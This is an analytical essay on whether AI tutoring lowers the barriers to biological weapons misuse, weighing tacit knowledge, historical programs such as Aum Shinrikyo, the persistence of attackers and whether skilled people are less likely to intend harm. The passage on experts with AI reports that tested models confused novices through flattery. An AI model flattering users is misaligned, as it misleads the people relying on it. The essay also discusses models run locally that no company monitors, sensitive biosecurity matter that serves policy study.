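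Part of her disagreement with the effort view is over what counts as effort, since know-how that takes years of practice also takes effort. But the effort barrier works by making people quit, and she thinks most of those who don't quit will fail anyway. A tutor that makes the work less discouraging will help a lot if people fail because they get discouraged, but much less if they fail because they are working in secret, from written instructions, with nobody beside them.

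### Know-how that isn't in the instructions

One of her examples comes from outside weapons work. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported such high measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western scientists suspected them of making up the numbers. The method involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union broke up, a Soviet scientist visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts that he greased the thread with skin oil instead of animal grease, by running it behind his ear or under his nose. Even after watching him, the British needed about a year to match his results.

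Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, describe three kinds of tacit knowledge. Weak tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but haven't, or have written down somewhere hard to find. The skin oil is an example. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like balancing on a bicycle, an example EBSCO uses to explain a similar classification by the sociologist Harry Collins. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to people who work together, as in a busy restaurant kitchen where no single cook could run the whole dinner service.

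An AI tutor should help most with weak tacit knowledge, because a model trained on enough old papers and forum posts may well be able to supply details like the skin oil. It can't do the learner's practice for them, and it can supply only some of what a colleague would know, because it has no experience of the place where they are working.

The sapphire story also involves persistence. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks scientists keep trying through repeated failure when they have seen someone else succeed. The British kept trying for a year because a visitor had shown them that the result was real. Someone alone with a chatbot has only its assurance that success is possible, and may give up sooner.

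Her main evidence comes from the Soviet weapons program. The designers of one weapon sent another facility a sample and 400 pages of documentation, but its staff tried for two years without success. Even after the designers came to work alongside them, production took another three years. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she attributes the delay to gaps in knowledge and the need to adapt the procedure to a different site. The second facility's eventual product differed from the original. American veterans told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough.

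Professionals with state backing couldn't work from 400 pages, which suggests that a beginner with a chatbot would have little chance. But their programs wanted reliable military weapons in large quantities, so a smaller and cruder attack would probably take less time.

Other scholars complain that governments overlook know-how when they judge what is dangerous. In *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* (2014), Kathleen Vogel describes how a US advisory panel handled two controversial virus experiments. The panel examined the manuscripts and talked to the two lead scientists. It didn't visit the laboratories or do in-depth interviews with the teams that had spent several years on the work, so it couldn't tell whether anyone else could repeat the experiments.

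Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, looked for the term "tacit knowledge" in six influential reports on synthetic biology or biosecurity and found it in none. They think institutions ignore the idea because it is inconvenient for promoters of synthetic biology, who want to say they are making biology easy to engineer, and for security bodies, which have a threat to manage. This motive is much harder to establish than the omission, which is easy to check.

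The barrier can still get lower. Revill and Jefferson (2014) argue that information technology has already partly eroded some kinds of tacit knowledge, and that leaving tacit knowledge out still distorts the picture of the threat. Both claims can be true, and a decade later the disagreement is mostly about how much has eroded.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of whether determination and money are enough. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls its biological program the most extensive known of any non-state group. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and built large facilities for them. The head of the biological program had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. A lack of resources, which is part of Amodei's explanation, was not the problem.

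Much of what is publicly known about the cult's program comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig et al., 2011), which draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders, some of them on death row. In 1990 and again in 1993, members released what they had made, and it doesn't seem to have hurt anyone. One man fell into a tank of the supposed poison and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness.

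Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the research, gave part of his explanation in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He said that growing the organisms takes "a hands-on feel", which the lead scientist hadn't gained from his training in a neighboring field. Someone with suitable training can follow the recipe for chemical weapons, and the cult did succeed with those, killing about 20 people in two attacks.

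Danzig found it striking that the cult "kept coming back to this" after so many errors, so impatience doesn't explain its failure. The cult got past the tedium and still failed, which is some evidence against the view that effort is the main barrier.

The cult's organization made matters worse. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to please the guru, Shoko Asahara. The police were remarkably lax, but they disrupted the work by accident. In 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the cult was building weapons facilities there. Aum expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) finds that secrecy makes it harder for knowledge to spread within a program. In the podcast she adds that covert programs tend to promote people for loyalty, often over more competent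 colleagues.

Aum's failure is less reassuring if it was partly the cult's own fault. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, thinks that bungling mattered as much as the inherent difficulty and that future groups may be less inept. A knowledgeable adviser would probably have caught some of the mistakes, and a good AI tutor might have filled that role. But Aum may well not have listened, since little bad news reached Asahara. He eventually decided that Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

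Bleek also warns against generalizing from one very strange case, but he thinks that if the cult had solved one problem, several others would probably still have stopped it.

### Materials, premises and getting caught

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes whole-chain risk analysis, which examines how AI affects every stage of a project, including access to materials, equipment and specialist skills, because information is typically needed only early on. The paper cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials.

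Peppin and colleagues also reviewed four studies of whether chatbots helped people plan an attack. One had no comparison group using only the internet. Two others found no statistically significant gain, and the fourth reported a small gain but gave too little detail to judge it. The models tested are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Even if similar studies of current models found a large gain in planning, they would not show whether a person could carry out the plan.

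Looking at the whole chain can make the risk look larger as well as smaller. Suppose a project has five stages, a novice has a 20% chance of getting through each, and the stages are independent. The chance of getting through all five is

0.2^5 = 0.00032

or about 1 in 3,100. A tutor that made success at one stage certain would raise this to 1 in 625. A tutor that merely doubled the chance at every stage, to 40%, would raise it to about 1 in 100. So an AI system that is a little useful everywhere can matter more than one that solves a single problem completely, and a test of one stage would miss most of its effect. On the other hand, if the novice has no chance at one of the stages, because nobody will sell them what they need or they have nowhere to work, help with the other four achieves nothing.

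Materials are also useless without skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recalls that Libya bought centrifuges for enriching uranium but left them in their crates because it had nobody who knew how to use them. She supports export controls partly because they force a covert program to buy parts from whoever will sell them. Those parts may not fit together, and making them fit takes more research, which exposes gaps in the staff's knowledge.

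How strong these barriers are depends partly on policy. Transformer reported in early 2026 that no US rule required companies selling made-to-order DNA to check what their customers were buying. Batalis said a bad actor might not need to evade the checks. Manheim said most of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. If the third view is right, most of the effort should go into those non-AI measures, but it also means that people are relying on barriers that may have gaps.

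AI tutoring could raise or lower the risk of detection. A person who needs advice normally has to ask someone, who may become suspicious. A chatbot lets them ask in private, but the company running it may be watching for such questions, as the cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 show. If the model runs on the person's own computer, no company is monitoring the questions.

### How much skill is enough?

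Jia and colleagues at SecureBio think the tacit knowledge argument doesn't distinguish easy skills from hard ones. They rank the skills by how long a beginner takes to learn them, and claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

| Skill | Time to learn, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
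| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that expert judgment is a barrier for novices, but they object to treating the basic skills at the top of the table as if those also took years to learn. They point out that hundreds of thousands of people do laboratory work in their jobs or studies, and that about 7,500 students a year, some still in high school, enter a competition to engineer biological systems.

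The students are good evidence that beginners can learn quickly, but weaker evidence that they can do so alone, since they generally have teammates, teachers and a laboratory. The times in the table are estimates by experienced scientists, who tend to forget how hard it was to start.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doesn't deny that people can learn basic techniques, but she says instructions always need adapting to the place where someone uses them, because the water, equipment and supplies differ. That adaptation is in the fourth row of the table and takes months to years. Jia and colleagues' argument, by contrast, holds only if a dangerous project can succeed with the first three rows alone. A public article can't set out the evidence for that without being dangerous itself, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust Jia and colleagues.

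If Jia and colleagues are right, the effort barrier matters again. A few months of dull practice wouldn't stop a determined person, but it might stop most of the disturbed people Amodei describes. The argument by Jia and colleagues weakens the claim that a lack of know-how stops nearly everyone, but unwillingness to practice might be one of the things that does.

Brent and McKelvey, writing for RAND, say safety assessments should stop assuming that tacit knowledge is necessary. Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia explains in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) that they break tacit knowledge down into separate abilities that someone could describe in words and an AI system could therefore teach. Harvard's Belfer Center likewise says language models can "substitute for previously tacit knowledge".

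Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training who used information he found online to teach himself to make a bomb. His notes show that he had to choose between alternatives, work around practical constraints and deal with one unexpected problem after another. Brent and McKelvey think this was more complex than much of the laboratory work that people assume only trained biologists can do.

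Breivik's case shows that one persistent person can use the internet and a lot of trial and error in place of a teacher. But he was doing chemistry, which Danzig concluded from Aum is much closer to following a recipe than biology is. Breivik's manifesto also advocated biological weapons, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained any or could make them. We don't know whether he tried. He also worked without AI, so his case is stronger evidence that persistence matters than that tutoring does.

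In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that people who equate tacit knowledge with tips a machine can put into words are leaving out most of it. People acquire some skills without noticing, by working next to someone for months, and they can't write instructions for what they don't know they know. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera similarly argues that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also thinks beginners wouldn't spot critical errors in AI advice.

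Her point about errors gets weaker as the models make fewer of them. In 2024 she doubted that a machine could judge whether a scientist's cells looked healthy, because she thought such judgments always need a human at some point. Models now comfortably beat expert virologists at diagnosing laboratory problems from a description, which suggests that more of this knowledge can be put into words than she expected. Her point about learning by doing holds up better, because someone with a correct diagnosis still has to do the work by hand.

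### Experts with AI

Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. A disgruntled postdoctoral virology researcher with AI help is more likely to succeed than an untrained person who wants to cause harm. Google and Anthropic had experts test Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6 for dangerous help. The models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices with flattery, missing detail and poor judgment.

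This is what the tacit knowledge argument predicts. An expert knows what to ask, can tell when an answer is wrong, may already have access to a laboratory, and has already done most of the studying. AI could save experts time in moving into a neighboring field, which is roughly the help that Aum's lead scientist needed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks they would still have to experiment a good deal, since experience with one organism carries over poorly to another.

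Specialists don't all agree. The national security experts in the survey that Bettelheim and Owens cite worried mainly about AI helping less skilled people. Both groups are guessing, since nobody has a record of AI-assisted attacks. Experts in the relevant fields are also far fewer than novices, and their greater ability makes them a greater threat only if enough of them want to do harm.

### Laboratories that run themselves

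If machines could do the bench work, it would matter much less how long it takes to train people to do it. People have hoped for and feared this for some time. Marris and colleagues quote an article that describes synthetic biology as in part "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge".

AutoDNA, a laboratory that scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* in 2026, lets people run molecular biology experiments with much less practical expertise than they would need at a bench. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) explains that AutoDNA's AI agents take a request in ordinary language, plan the experiment and operate the instruments that carry it out. In one demonstration, the system stored a digital message in DNA and read it back.

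This doesn't show that novices could do dangerous work. Turner points out that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, interpreted some of the results and stepped in when equipment failed. The experiments involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no living cells or animals. The study didn't test whether novices could use the system for anything harmful, or measure how much it would help them.

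Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects automation to disappoint, because new machines usually automate only part of a job and create problems that take expertise to solve. A former student of hers found that even a very common laboratory machine automates only one step. This fairly describes AutoDNA today, but it is a poor basis for predicting the next ten years. Software is also advancing. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents can already begin to use specialist biology programs.

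A laboratory like this would let people delegate physical work as well as writing and code, so they could skip much of the practice. They would still need access, which the laboratory's operator could refuse. In a commentary that Turner quotes, James Zou recommends screening proposed experiments before the laboratory carries them out. AutoDNA's simulation can catch mistakes such as taking a measurement before the sample is in the instrument, but deciding whether to run an experiment at all requires a separate check.

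## How long people who intend harm keep trying

Impatience gives more protection if fewer would-be misusers would stick with a hard project for months. Nobody has followed such people and counted who stopped. Righetti needed a figure for his model, so he estimated one from past plots, a survey and some ordinary habits. This figure, the perseverance rate, is the share of people willing to put in one month of effort who would continue for longer.

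| Months of effort | Share still willing | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | (starting point) |
| 3 | 32% | 20–60% |
| 6 | 16% | 7–40% |
| 12 | 8% | 2–30% |
| 24 | 4% | 1–20% |

He stops at two years because a science graduate willing to spend longer learning laboratory biology could get a doctorate instead. The ranges are very wide, and the curve leaves out anyone who gives up in the first few weeks. If half of all would-be misusers gave up that early, only 4% of the whole group would last a year, rather than 8%.

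Apart from rounding, the share who last *t* months is

1/*t*

so half of the people still trying give up each time the total time doubles. That is very different from quitting at a steady rate. A steady rate that left 32% of people at three months would leave only about 0.2% at twelve. On Righetti's curve 8% are left, because people who have already lasted a while are less likely to quit in any given month. This could happen even if nobody became more patient, since the least patient people leave first.

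### Where the figures come from

Rose Hadshar read public accounts of 13 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons plots since the Second World War and estimated how many months each had taken. She did the same for 14 plots by lone attackers since September 2001, mostly with explosives. She took these 14 cases from Hamm and Spaaij's list of American cases in *Lone Wolf Terrorism in America*.

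Righetti also used research on how lone attackers prepare. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014), in *Bombing Alone*, studied the backgrounds and earlier behavior of 119 lone-actor terrorists. Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, examined 55 cases, most of them from the same set, in more detail. Righetti sorted the preparations by how much effort they seemed to take. About 80% of attackers had done something that took little effort, 40% something harder and 20% something harder still. He tentatively matched these levels to one, two and four months of work.

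In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) about what proportion of lone attackers would spend at least a given number of months developing a biological weapon.

As a sanity check, Righetti looked at how long people keep up ordinary commitments, such as diets, New Year's resolutions, gym memberships and free online courses. The table compares his curve with the sources for which he gives percentages by month.

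| Share lasting at least | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's curve | 32% | 16% | 8% | 4% |
| Plots with unconventional weapons | over 46% | over 38% | over 23% | over 8% |
| Plots by lone attackers | over 67% | over 33% | over 7% | over 7% |
| Experts' median guess | 50% | 20% | 8% | – |
| Superforecasters' median guess | 50% | 25% | 8% | – |
| Dieters in a trial | under 71% | under 44% | – | – |
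| New Year's resolutions | under 65% | under 49% | under 48% | – |
| Online courses | 64% | over 9% | – | – |

The figures for plots are minimums because many plots ended in an arrest, and the plotters might otherwise have continued. Righetti treats the figures for diets as maximums because an attacker's task is harder than dieting. He also treats the figures for resolutions as maximums because they are self-reported, and he expects that fewer people actually kept going. He treats the figures for online courses as minimums because he expects attackers to be more motivated than students.

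Almost every figure in the table is above the curve at three months, so 32% looks low. The survey figures are from Righetti's appendix. His main text gives lower ones (about 35% at three months, 15% at six, 5% at twelve and 1% at twenty-four), which are much closer to the curve. The lone attackers' preparations match the curve most closely, with the share halving each time the duration doubles. But Righetti chose the number of months for each level himself. He says he did so before he knew the survey results.

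The sources differ more on how many people are still trying after a year. At least 23% of the plots with unconventional weapons lasted that long (only three cases), compared with at least 7% of the lone plots (only one case). The results for ordinary habits also differ. About as many people kept their resolutions for a year as for six months, while very few students finished the longest online courses.

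Righetti found that curves of this general kind fit the data from all his sources fairly well and from most of them very well. This is weaker support than it sounds, because each source has only a few data points and their values steadily fall. A curve with adjustable steepness will fit almost any such set.

How long ordinary people persist may also be a poor guide to how long attackers will. *The Base Rate Study* compared lone-actor terrorists with a sample of the general population and found low self-control, thrill-seeking and unemployment more common among the terrorists. Low self-control should make them quit sooner than most people, but those who are out of work have more time to study.

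### What planning times measure

None of the 55 people whom Schuurman and colleagues studied had given up. About three quarters carried out an attack, and the authorities arrested the rest when their plans were well advanced. Only 13% took steps to raise extra money, and Schuurman and colleagues think this is because most of the attacks were cheap. So when Righetti finds fewer people at each successive level of effort, he may be measuring how few attacks need elaborate preparation rather than how many people lose patience.

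In *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors*, Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues used mainly federal court records to date the preparations for terrorist incidents in the United States between 1980 and 2016. The median planning time was 108 days, but the mean was 310 because a few plans took years, the longest nearly seven.

More sophisticated attacks generally took much longer to plan. Among the least sophisticated attacks, 49% took 20 days or less to plan and 9% took more than 285 days. Among the most sophisticated, 6% took 20 days or less and 41% took more than 285. This may be because more patient people choose harder attacks, or because harder attacks take longer. Someone who attacked after two months might have been willing to continue for a year if the plan had required it.

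Even so, the lone attackers in these records look more persistent than Righetti's curve suggests. About 81% of them planned for more than 20 days. Of those, 54% planned for more than 95 days and 28% for more than 285. On Righetti's curve, about 32% of the people who put in a month would still be trying at three months, and about 11% at nine and a half months.

The figures differ partly because Righetti's curve uses months of effort, while Smith and colleagues counted calendar days. A typical plan began about six months before the incident, but little happened in the first three. The last month accounted for 44% of the preparations made in the final year. A plan that lasted half a year may therefore have involved only a few weeks of work.

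Little of that work was study. Smith and colleagues could date the preparations for 272 incidents, but they found a dated attempt to acquire expertise in only 72 of them. The true number is probably higher, since court files seldom record what people read at home. Still, most of these people were collecting materials or watching a target, which is less discouraging than repeatedly failing at the same experiment, so their planning times are weak evidence about how long they would have kept studying.

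### How much a shorter project would matter

If the curve is roughly right, shortening a project greatly increases the share of people who see it through. Of the people who put in a month, about 8% would last twelve months and about 32% would last three. A tutor that cut the time needed from twelve months to three would therefore quadruple the share who last long enough, even if people were no more persistent than before. Righetti doesn't do this calculation, but it follows from his figures.

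The multiple depends on how steep the curve is, and Righetti allows for anything from 1/*t*^0.5 to 1/*t*^1.55. The same cut would only double the share of people who last on the shallowest curve but would multiply it by almost nine on the steepest, though from a much smaller starting share.

A project's original length matters too. Among people who put in a month, cutting a project from 24 months to 12 would double the share who last to the end, and so would cutting one from 6 months to 3. But the first cut would keep only 4 more of every 100 people, while the second would keep 16 more.

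Lasting to the end isn't the same as succeeding, and Righetti uses an invented example to combine the two. Ten people would put in one month, but only two of them would put in three. One month allows one attempt, with a 10% chance of success. Three months allow three attempts, with a 50% chance overall. The expected number of successes is

8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8

If AI let people fit three attempts into one month, all ten would have the 50% chance of success, and the expected number of successes would rise to 5. The example assumes that people learn from their failures, since three independent attempts with a 10% chance each would give only a 27% chance of success. To have this effect, an AI tutor would have to speed up that learning as well as the attempts.

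Righetti says the gain would be small if people were at either extreme of persistence. If nearly everyone gave up immediately, only an extremely powerful AI would make much difference. If everyone were as persistent as Kaczynski, they would become experts anyway.

Righetti infers that, for the laboratory work in his model, AI would have a large effect only if it helped people who would otherwise stop after three to six months, as well as those willing to go on for more than a year. In the survey, the median respondent gave science graduates a 0.8% chance of success after three months of work, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Few people would last a year, but those who did would account for 63% of the expected successes, because most of the others would stop before they had much chance. To have a large effect, AI would therefore have to make novices much faster within their first few months,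 which he considers a comparatively high bar.

On his own curve, a tutor may have to shorten the work even more to make a difference. Of every 100 people who put in a month, 68 would stop before the end of the third month, and only 16 between the third and the sixth. Even if a tutor cut a year's work to three months, about two thirds of them would quit before finishing.

### Abandoned plans

All the evidence about real attackers leaves out people who gave up quietly, so, as Righetti points out, the recorded cases probably make attackers look more persistent than they are. Hamm and Spaaij counted at least 34 threats and aborted attacks by lone attackers before September 2001, but a count like theirs can include an aborted attack only if somebody found out about it.

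Missing cases could change the result substantially. Of the 13 plots with unconventional weapons, 6 (46%) seem to have lasted at least three months. If another 13 plots had ended unnoticed before then, the true share would be 6 out of 26, or 23%. If another 39 had, it would be 12%.

Arrests bias the figures in the other direction, by making plotters look less persistent. If the police cut short all seven of the shorter plots, every one of those plotters might have been willing to continue. The 13 cases are therefore compatible with almost any estimate of how long people who intend harm keep trying. The survey can't answer the question because its respondents had no record of abandoned plans either.

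Someone who gives up on a hard method may still attack with an easier one. Righetti thinks many people would be unwilling to spend long on biological weapons because they have easier options, and Aum Shinrikyo turned to chemical weapons when its biological work failed. Schuurman and colleagues found that many lone attackers started gathering weapons before they had decided on a target, which suggests that some people fit their plans to what they can already do. The effort barrier may keep such people from causing a catastrophe, but they may still carry out a smaller attack.

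### Different people and visible progress

Righetti uses the same curve for biologists with doctorates, science graduates and everyone else. He cites the survey, in which experts expected only minor differences in persistence between skilled and unskilled people. But he suggests biologists might keep trying longer because they are more confident of succeeding.

If so, a single curve probably overstates how many untrained people would keep trying and understates how many experts would. It may also underestimate everyone's patience, because someone who chooses such a difficult weapon may be unusually determined.

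The curve also treats patience as fixed from the start, though people probably adjust it according to how a project is going. Schuurman and colleagues assume that motivation has to be kept up, and that most people can't do this "without some sense that something is doable". Kaczynski kept going for 17 years, but for most of that time he knew he could build a working bomb. A person whose first ten attempts have all failed has much less reason to continue.

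A tutor that produced early successes could therefore make people more persistent while also shortening the work. Suppose it cut a project from twelve months to six. On Righetti's central curve, the share of people who keep going to the end would rise from 8% to 16%. If the early successes also moved people onto the shallowest curve in his range, 41% would last the six months, about five times the original 8%.

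Nobody has measured whether AI help has this effect on people who intend harm. An AI tutor might also weaken their persistence. Someone accustomed to quick answers may be less willing to do the parts of the work that stay slow, and being told too early that they will succeed could make the next failure harder to take.

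## Whether skilled people are less likely to intend harm

Righetti assumes that trained biologists are as patient as everyone else, but he does not assume that the two groups are equally likely to intend harm. He estimates how many people in each group would spend at least a month in a given year seriously trying to make a virus that could start an epidemic.

| Group | Attempts per million people per year | Range |
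|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 0.3 | 0.03–3 |
| Bachelor's degree in a STEM subject | 0.03 | 0.003–0.3 |
| Everyone else | 0.01 | 0.003–0.3 |

Amodei suspects that people with the ability to cause mass harm are less likely than others to want to. If he is right, the average person who lacks the skill today would be more dangerous with it than the average person who already has it, so teaching it more widely could greatly increase the risk of misuse.

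Williams and colleagues surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who saw an even larger gap than Righetti does. They estimated what share of experts and of non-experts would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon, intending to kill more than 10,000 people. Righetti summarizes their answers as about 1 in 100,000 for experts and 1 in 10 million for non-experts, a hundredfold difference. He doesn't fully trust these estimates, partly because two respondents gave figures as high as 1 in 1,000, and he treats them as an upper limit. That seems right, because his model counts about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean one or two attempts by them every year. His own rate would mean about one every 22 years.

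His figures are also uncertain. In an appendix, his best guess is one attempt per billion people per year, a tenth of the lowest rate in the table. He based the tenfold gap between biologists and other science graduates on arguments rather than a count of attempts by occupation. Of the eleven experts and superforecasters who reviewed his estimates, four thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalized, for instance because they tend to earn more. Two thought the reverse, and one comment suggested that the personalities common among high-level scientists might make them more susceptible.

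### Wanting to do harm and trying to

Amodei is writing about who wants to kill large numbers of people, while Righetti is estimating who would try to do it in one particular way. Both could be right, because

attempts per person = (share who want mass harm) × (share of those who would try this method)

Biologists could be a tenth as likely as science graduates to want to kill on a huge scale and still be ten times as likely to attempt it with a virus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in a million science graduates want to kill on that scale, and that 1 in 300 of those would try to do it with a virus. That gives Righetti's figure of 0.03 attempts per million. If only 1 in a million biologists wants to, but a third of those would try a virus, the result is his figure of 0.3 per million.

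Righetti gives two reasons why expertise might have this effect. Biologists are more aware that the option exists, and they have a better chance of succeeding. He compares someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success with someone who expects three months of work and a 20% chance. The first faces 1,200 months of work per expected success, and the second faces 15. If people responded in proportion to that 80-fold difference, it would nearly account for the hundredfold difference in the second term of my invented example, though few people planning a massacre are likely to weigh effort against odds so carefully.

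Knowing how much harm an epidemic can cause may not be enough to make terrorist groups more interested in biological weapons. COVID-19 made that harm obvious to everyone, but Righetti cites research suggesting that it didn't make such weapons more prominent in the thinking of ISIS or al-Qaeda.

Airline pilots have good careers and the means of mass killing at hand. Righetti counts six murder-suicides or attempts by commercial pilots between 1970 and 2024, or roughly one per 3 million pilots per year. Public mass shootings in the United States occurred at a rate of about one per 66 million adults per year between 1976 and 2018. Righetti uses these figures only to argue that epidemic terrorism must be rarer still, but they also mean that pilots, who have a lot to lose, committed or attempted murder-suicide about 20 times as often as American adults carried out public mass shootings. With only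 six cases, and because crashing a plane takes minutes, the comparison can't show that skilled people would work for months towards a massacre. It does suggest that a career doesn't restrain everyone, and that having the means can matter more than being unusually violent.

### Education and extremism

Krueger and Malečková (2003), in *Education, Poverty and Terrorism*, found little sign that terrorists have less schooling than their neighbors, as we would expect if education made people less inclined to political violence. They compared 129 dead fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, with about 120,000 Lebanese people of similar age. Of the 78 fighters whose schooling they could trace, 47% had attended secondary school or gone further, compared with 38% of the population. Once they adjusted for age and region, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. University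 education, which matters more for technical skill, was about equally common in both groups (14% of fighters and 15% of the population).

Krueger and Malečková also report Claude Berrebi's finding that Palestinian suicide bombers were much more likely than other Palestinians to have finished high school and attended college, though he had educational data on only 44 bombers. This may be partly because the organizations could choose among volunteers. A Hamas leader told Nasra Hassan, a United Nations relief worker who interviewed nearly 250 militants and their associates, that so many young men volunteered that it was hard to select a few. Krueger and Malečková think recruiters may take education as a sign of commitment and competence. According to Hassan, the groups generally turned away married people with family responsibilities and anyone who was a family's only wage earner, so they also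 excluded some of the people with the most to lose.

The subject people study may matter more than how long they study. In *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, Gambetta and Hertog (2009) collected biographies of 404 members of violent Islamist groups, mostly from the Muslim world. Of the 284 whose education they could establish, 69% had been to university, at a time when only about 12% of young people in the Arab world went. Gambetta and Hertog knew the subject for 178 of these, and 78 (44%) had studied engineering. They would have expected about 18%, based on the share of male students who took engineering in those countries.

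Islamist extremists in Western countries were less educated. Gambetta and Hertog found evidence of university study for only 33 of 265, and about a fifth had a criminal background. Engineers still made up 13 of the 22 whose subject they knew. Because the general level of education among extremists was high in one setting and low in the other, it is hard to defend any universal rule about educated people and violence.

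The usual explanation, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Engineers of Jihad* (2009), is that these groups recruit engineers for their technical skills. In that case engineers would be more useful to extremists but no more willing to join them. Gambetta and Hertog reject this explanation. They told Good Authority that engineers were no more likely than other graduates to do technical jobs in the groups, and that only 15% of the engineers whose roles they could identify made bombs. They also doubt that engineers simply brought in their friends, because the pattern appears in almost every country and group, many of them unconnected.

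They think frustrated ambition is part of the answer. Engineering and medicine attract the most ambitious students in Muslim countries, and when economies faltered, many graduates couldn't find the careers they had expected. Saudi Arabia is an exception that supports this explanation, because engineers there have had good job prospects and only 2 of 20 Saudi radicals with a known university subject were engineers.

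The other part of the explanation is temperament. In surveys, engineering graduates were on average more easily disgusted, more attached to their own group and more in need of clear answers than other graduates, all traits that psychologists have linked to right-wing views. Gambetta and Hertog report in *Engineers of jihad* that engineers are absent from left-wing extremism, where social science and humanities students are prominent. These traits would help explain why. But the surveys covered ordinary engineers, and nobody tested the militants' personalities, so the case for temperament is weaker than the case for frustration.

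The Saudi figures also suggest what Amodei's negative correlation might depend on. He mentions both a disciplined personality and a promising career. The Saudi engineers had much the same training as engineers elsewhere, but differed in that they could get good jobs. If skilled people are restrained mainly by their careers, then those who lose their jobs, or never find one, may be no less likely than anyone else to intend harm. One of Righetti's reviewers worried that radicalization might currently be higher than usual because of cuts to US science funding.

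This evidence does not show that biologists are prone to extremism. Of the 178 violent Islamists whose subject of study is known, 23 (13%) had studied medicine, pharmacology or basic science, compared with about 10% of male students in Egypt and Jordan, the two countries for which Gambetta and Hertog give a comparison. In the nonviolent Islamist movements they examined, graduates in these subjects outnumbered engineers by 88 to 59. They also stress that militants are a minuscule share even of the engineering profession.

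### Self-control and stability

Amodei's argument is partly about personality, and the evidence on that part is thinner. *The Base Rate Study* found low self-control among lone-actor terrorists, which fits Amodei's picture of the undisciplined loner. Hassan had a very different impression of Palestinian suicide bombers, writing that none of them was uneducated, desperately poor, simple-minded or depressed.

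A likely reason for the contrast is that groups screen their members. An Islamic Jihad planner told Hassan that his group examined volunteers' motives to make sure they would go through with an attack. An unstable or impulsive person is a liability to such a group but can still act alone. If screening explains the contrast, the negative correlation between discipline and malice should be strongest among lone attackers, who are also the people an AI tutor would help most.

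The connection between ability and ordinary murder looks weak. Righetti cites data on American serial killers whose average IQ was 94.5, compared with a national average of 98. The difference is small, and the data include only killers whom the police identified. Intelligence also doesn't guarantee the discipline to finish things.

### Kaczynski and Ivins

Theodore Kaczynski sent bombs to try to bring down industrial society. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought he might have pursued a virus if modern biology had been more accessible in his day. He was both disciplined and malicious, but his mathematical training didn't give him the idea of bombing people or teach him how to do it, so he is poor evidence that expertise makes people more likely to attack. He had also left his university post in 1969, nine years before his first bomb, so he was no longer subject to any restraint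 an academic career provides.

Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines, fits Righetti's argument better. The FBI concluded that he was behind the 2001 anthrax letters, but he died in 2008 before prosecutors had charged him, so the case was never tried. Investigators suspected that he wanted to win political support for his vaccine research. If they were right, his expertise gave him both the ability to carry out the attack and a motive that hardly anyone outside his field could have had.

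His case gives only a very uncertain estimate of the rate. One attacker among 150,000 biologists over 25 years is about 0.27 per million per year, very close to Righetti's 0.3, though he derives his figure differently. But with a single event, the 95% range for the true rate runs from below 0.01 to about 1.5, and the bottom of that range is lower than Righetti's figure for people with no scientific training. The material in the letters also doesn't spread from person to person, so they wouldn't count as an attempt to start an epidemic. If Ivins was innocent, the count might be zero.

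### Who gets into the record

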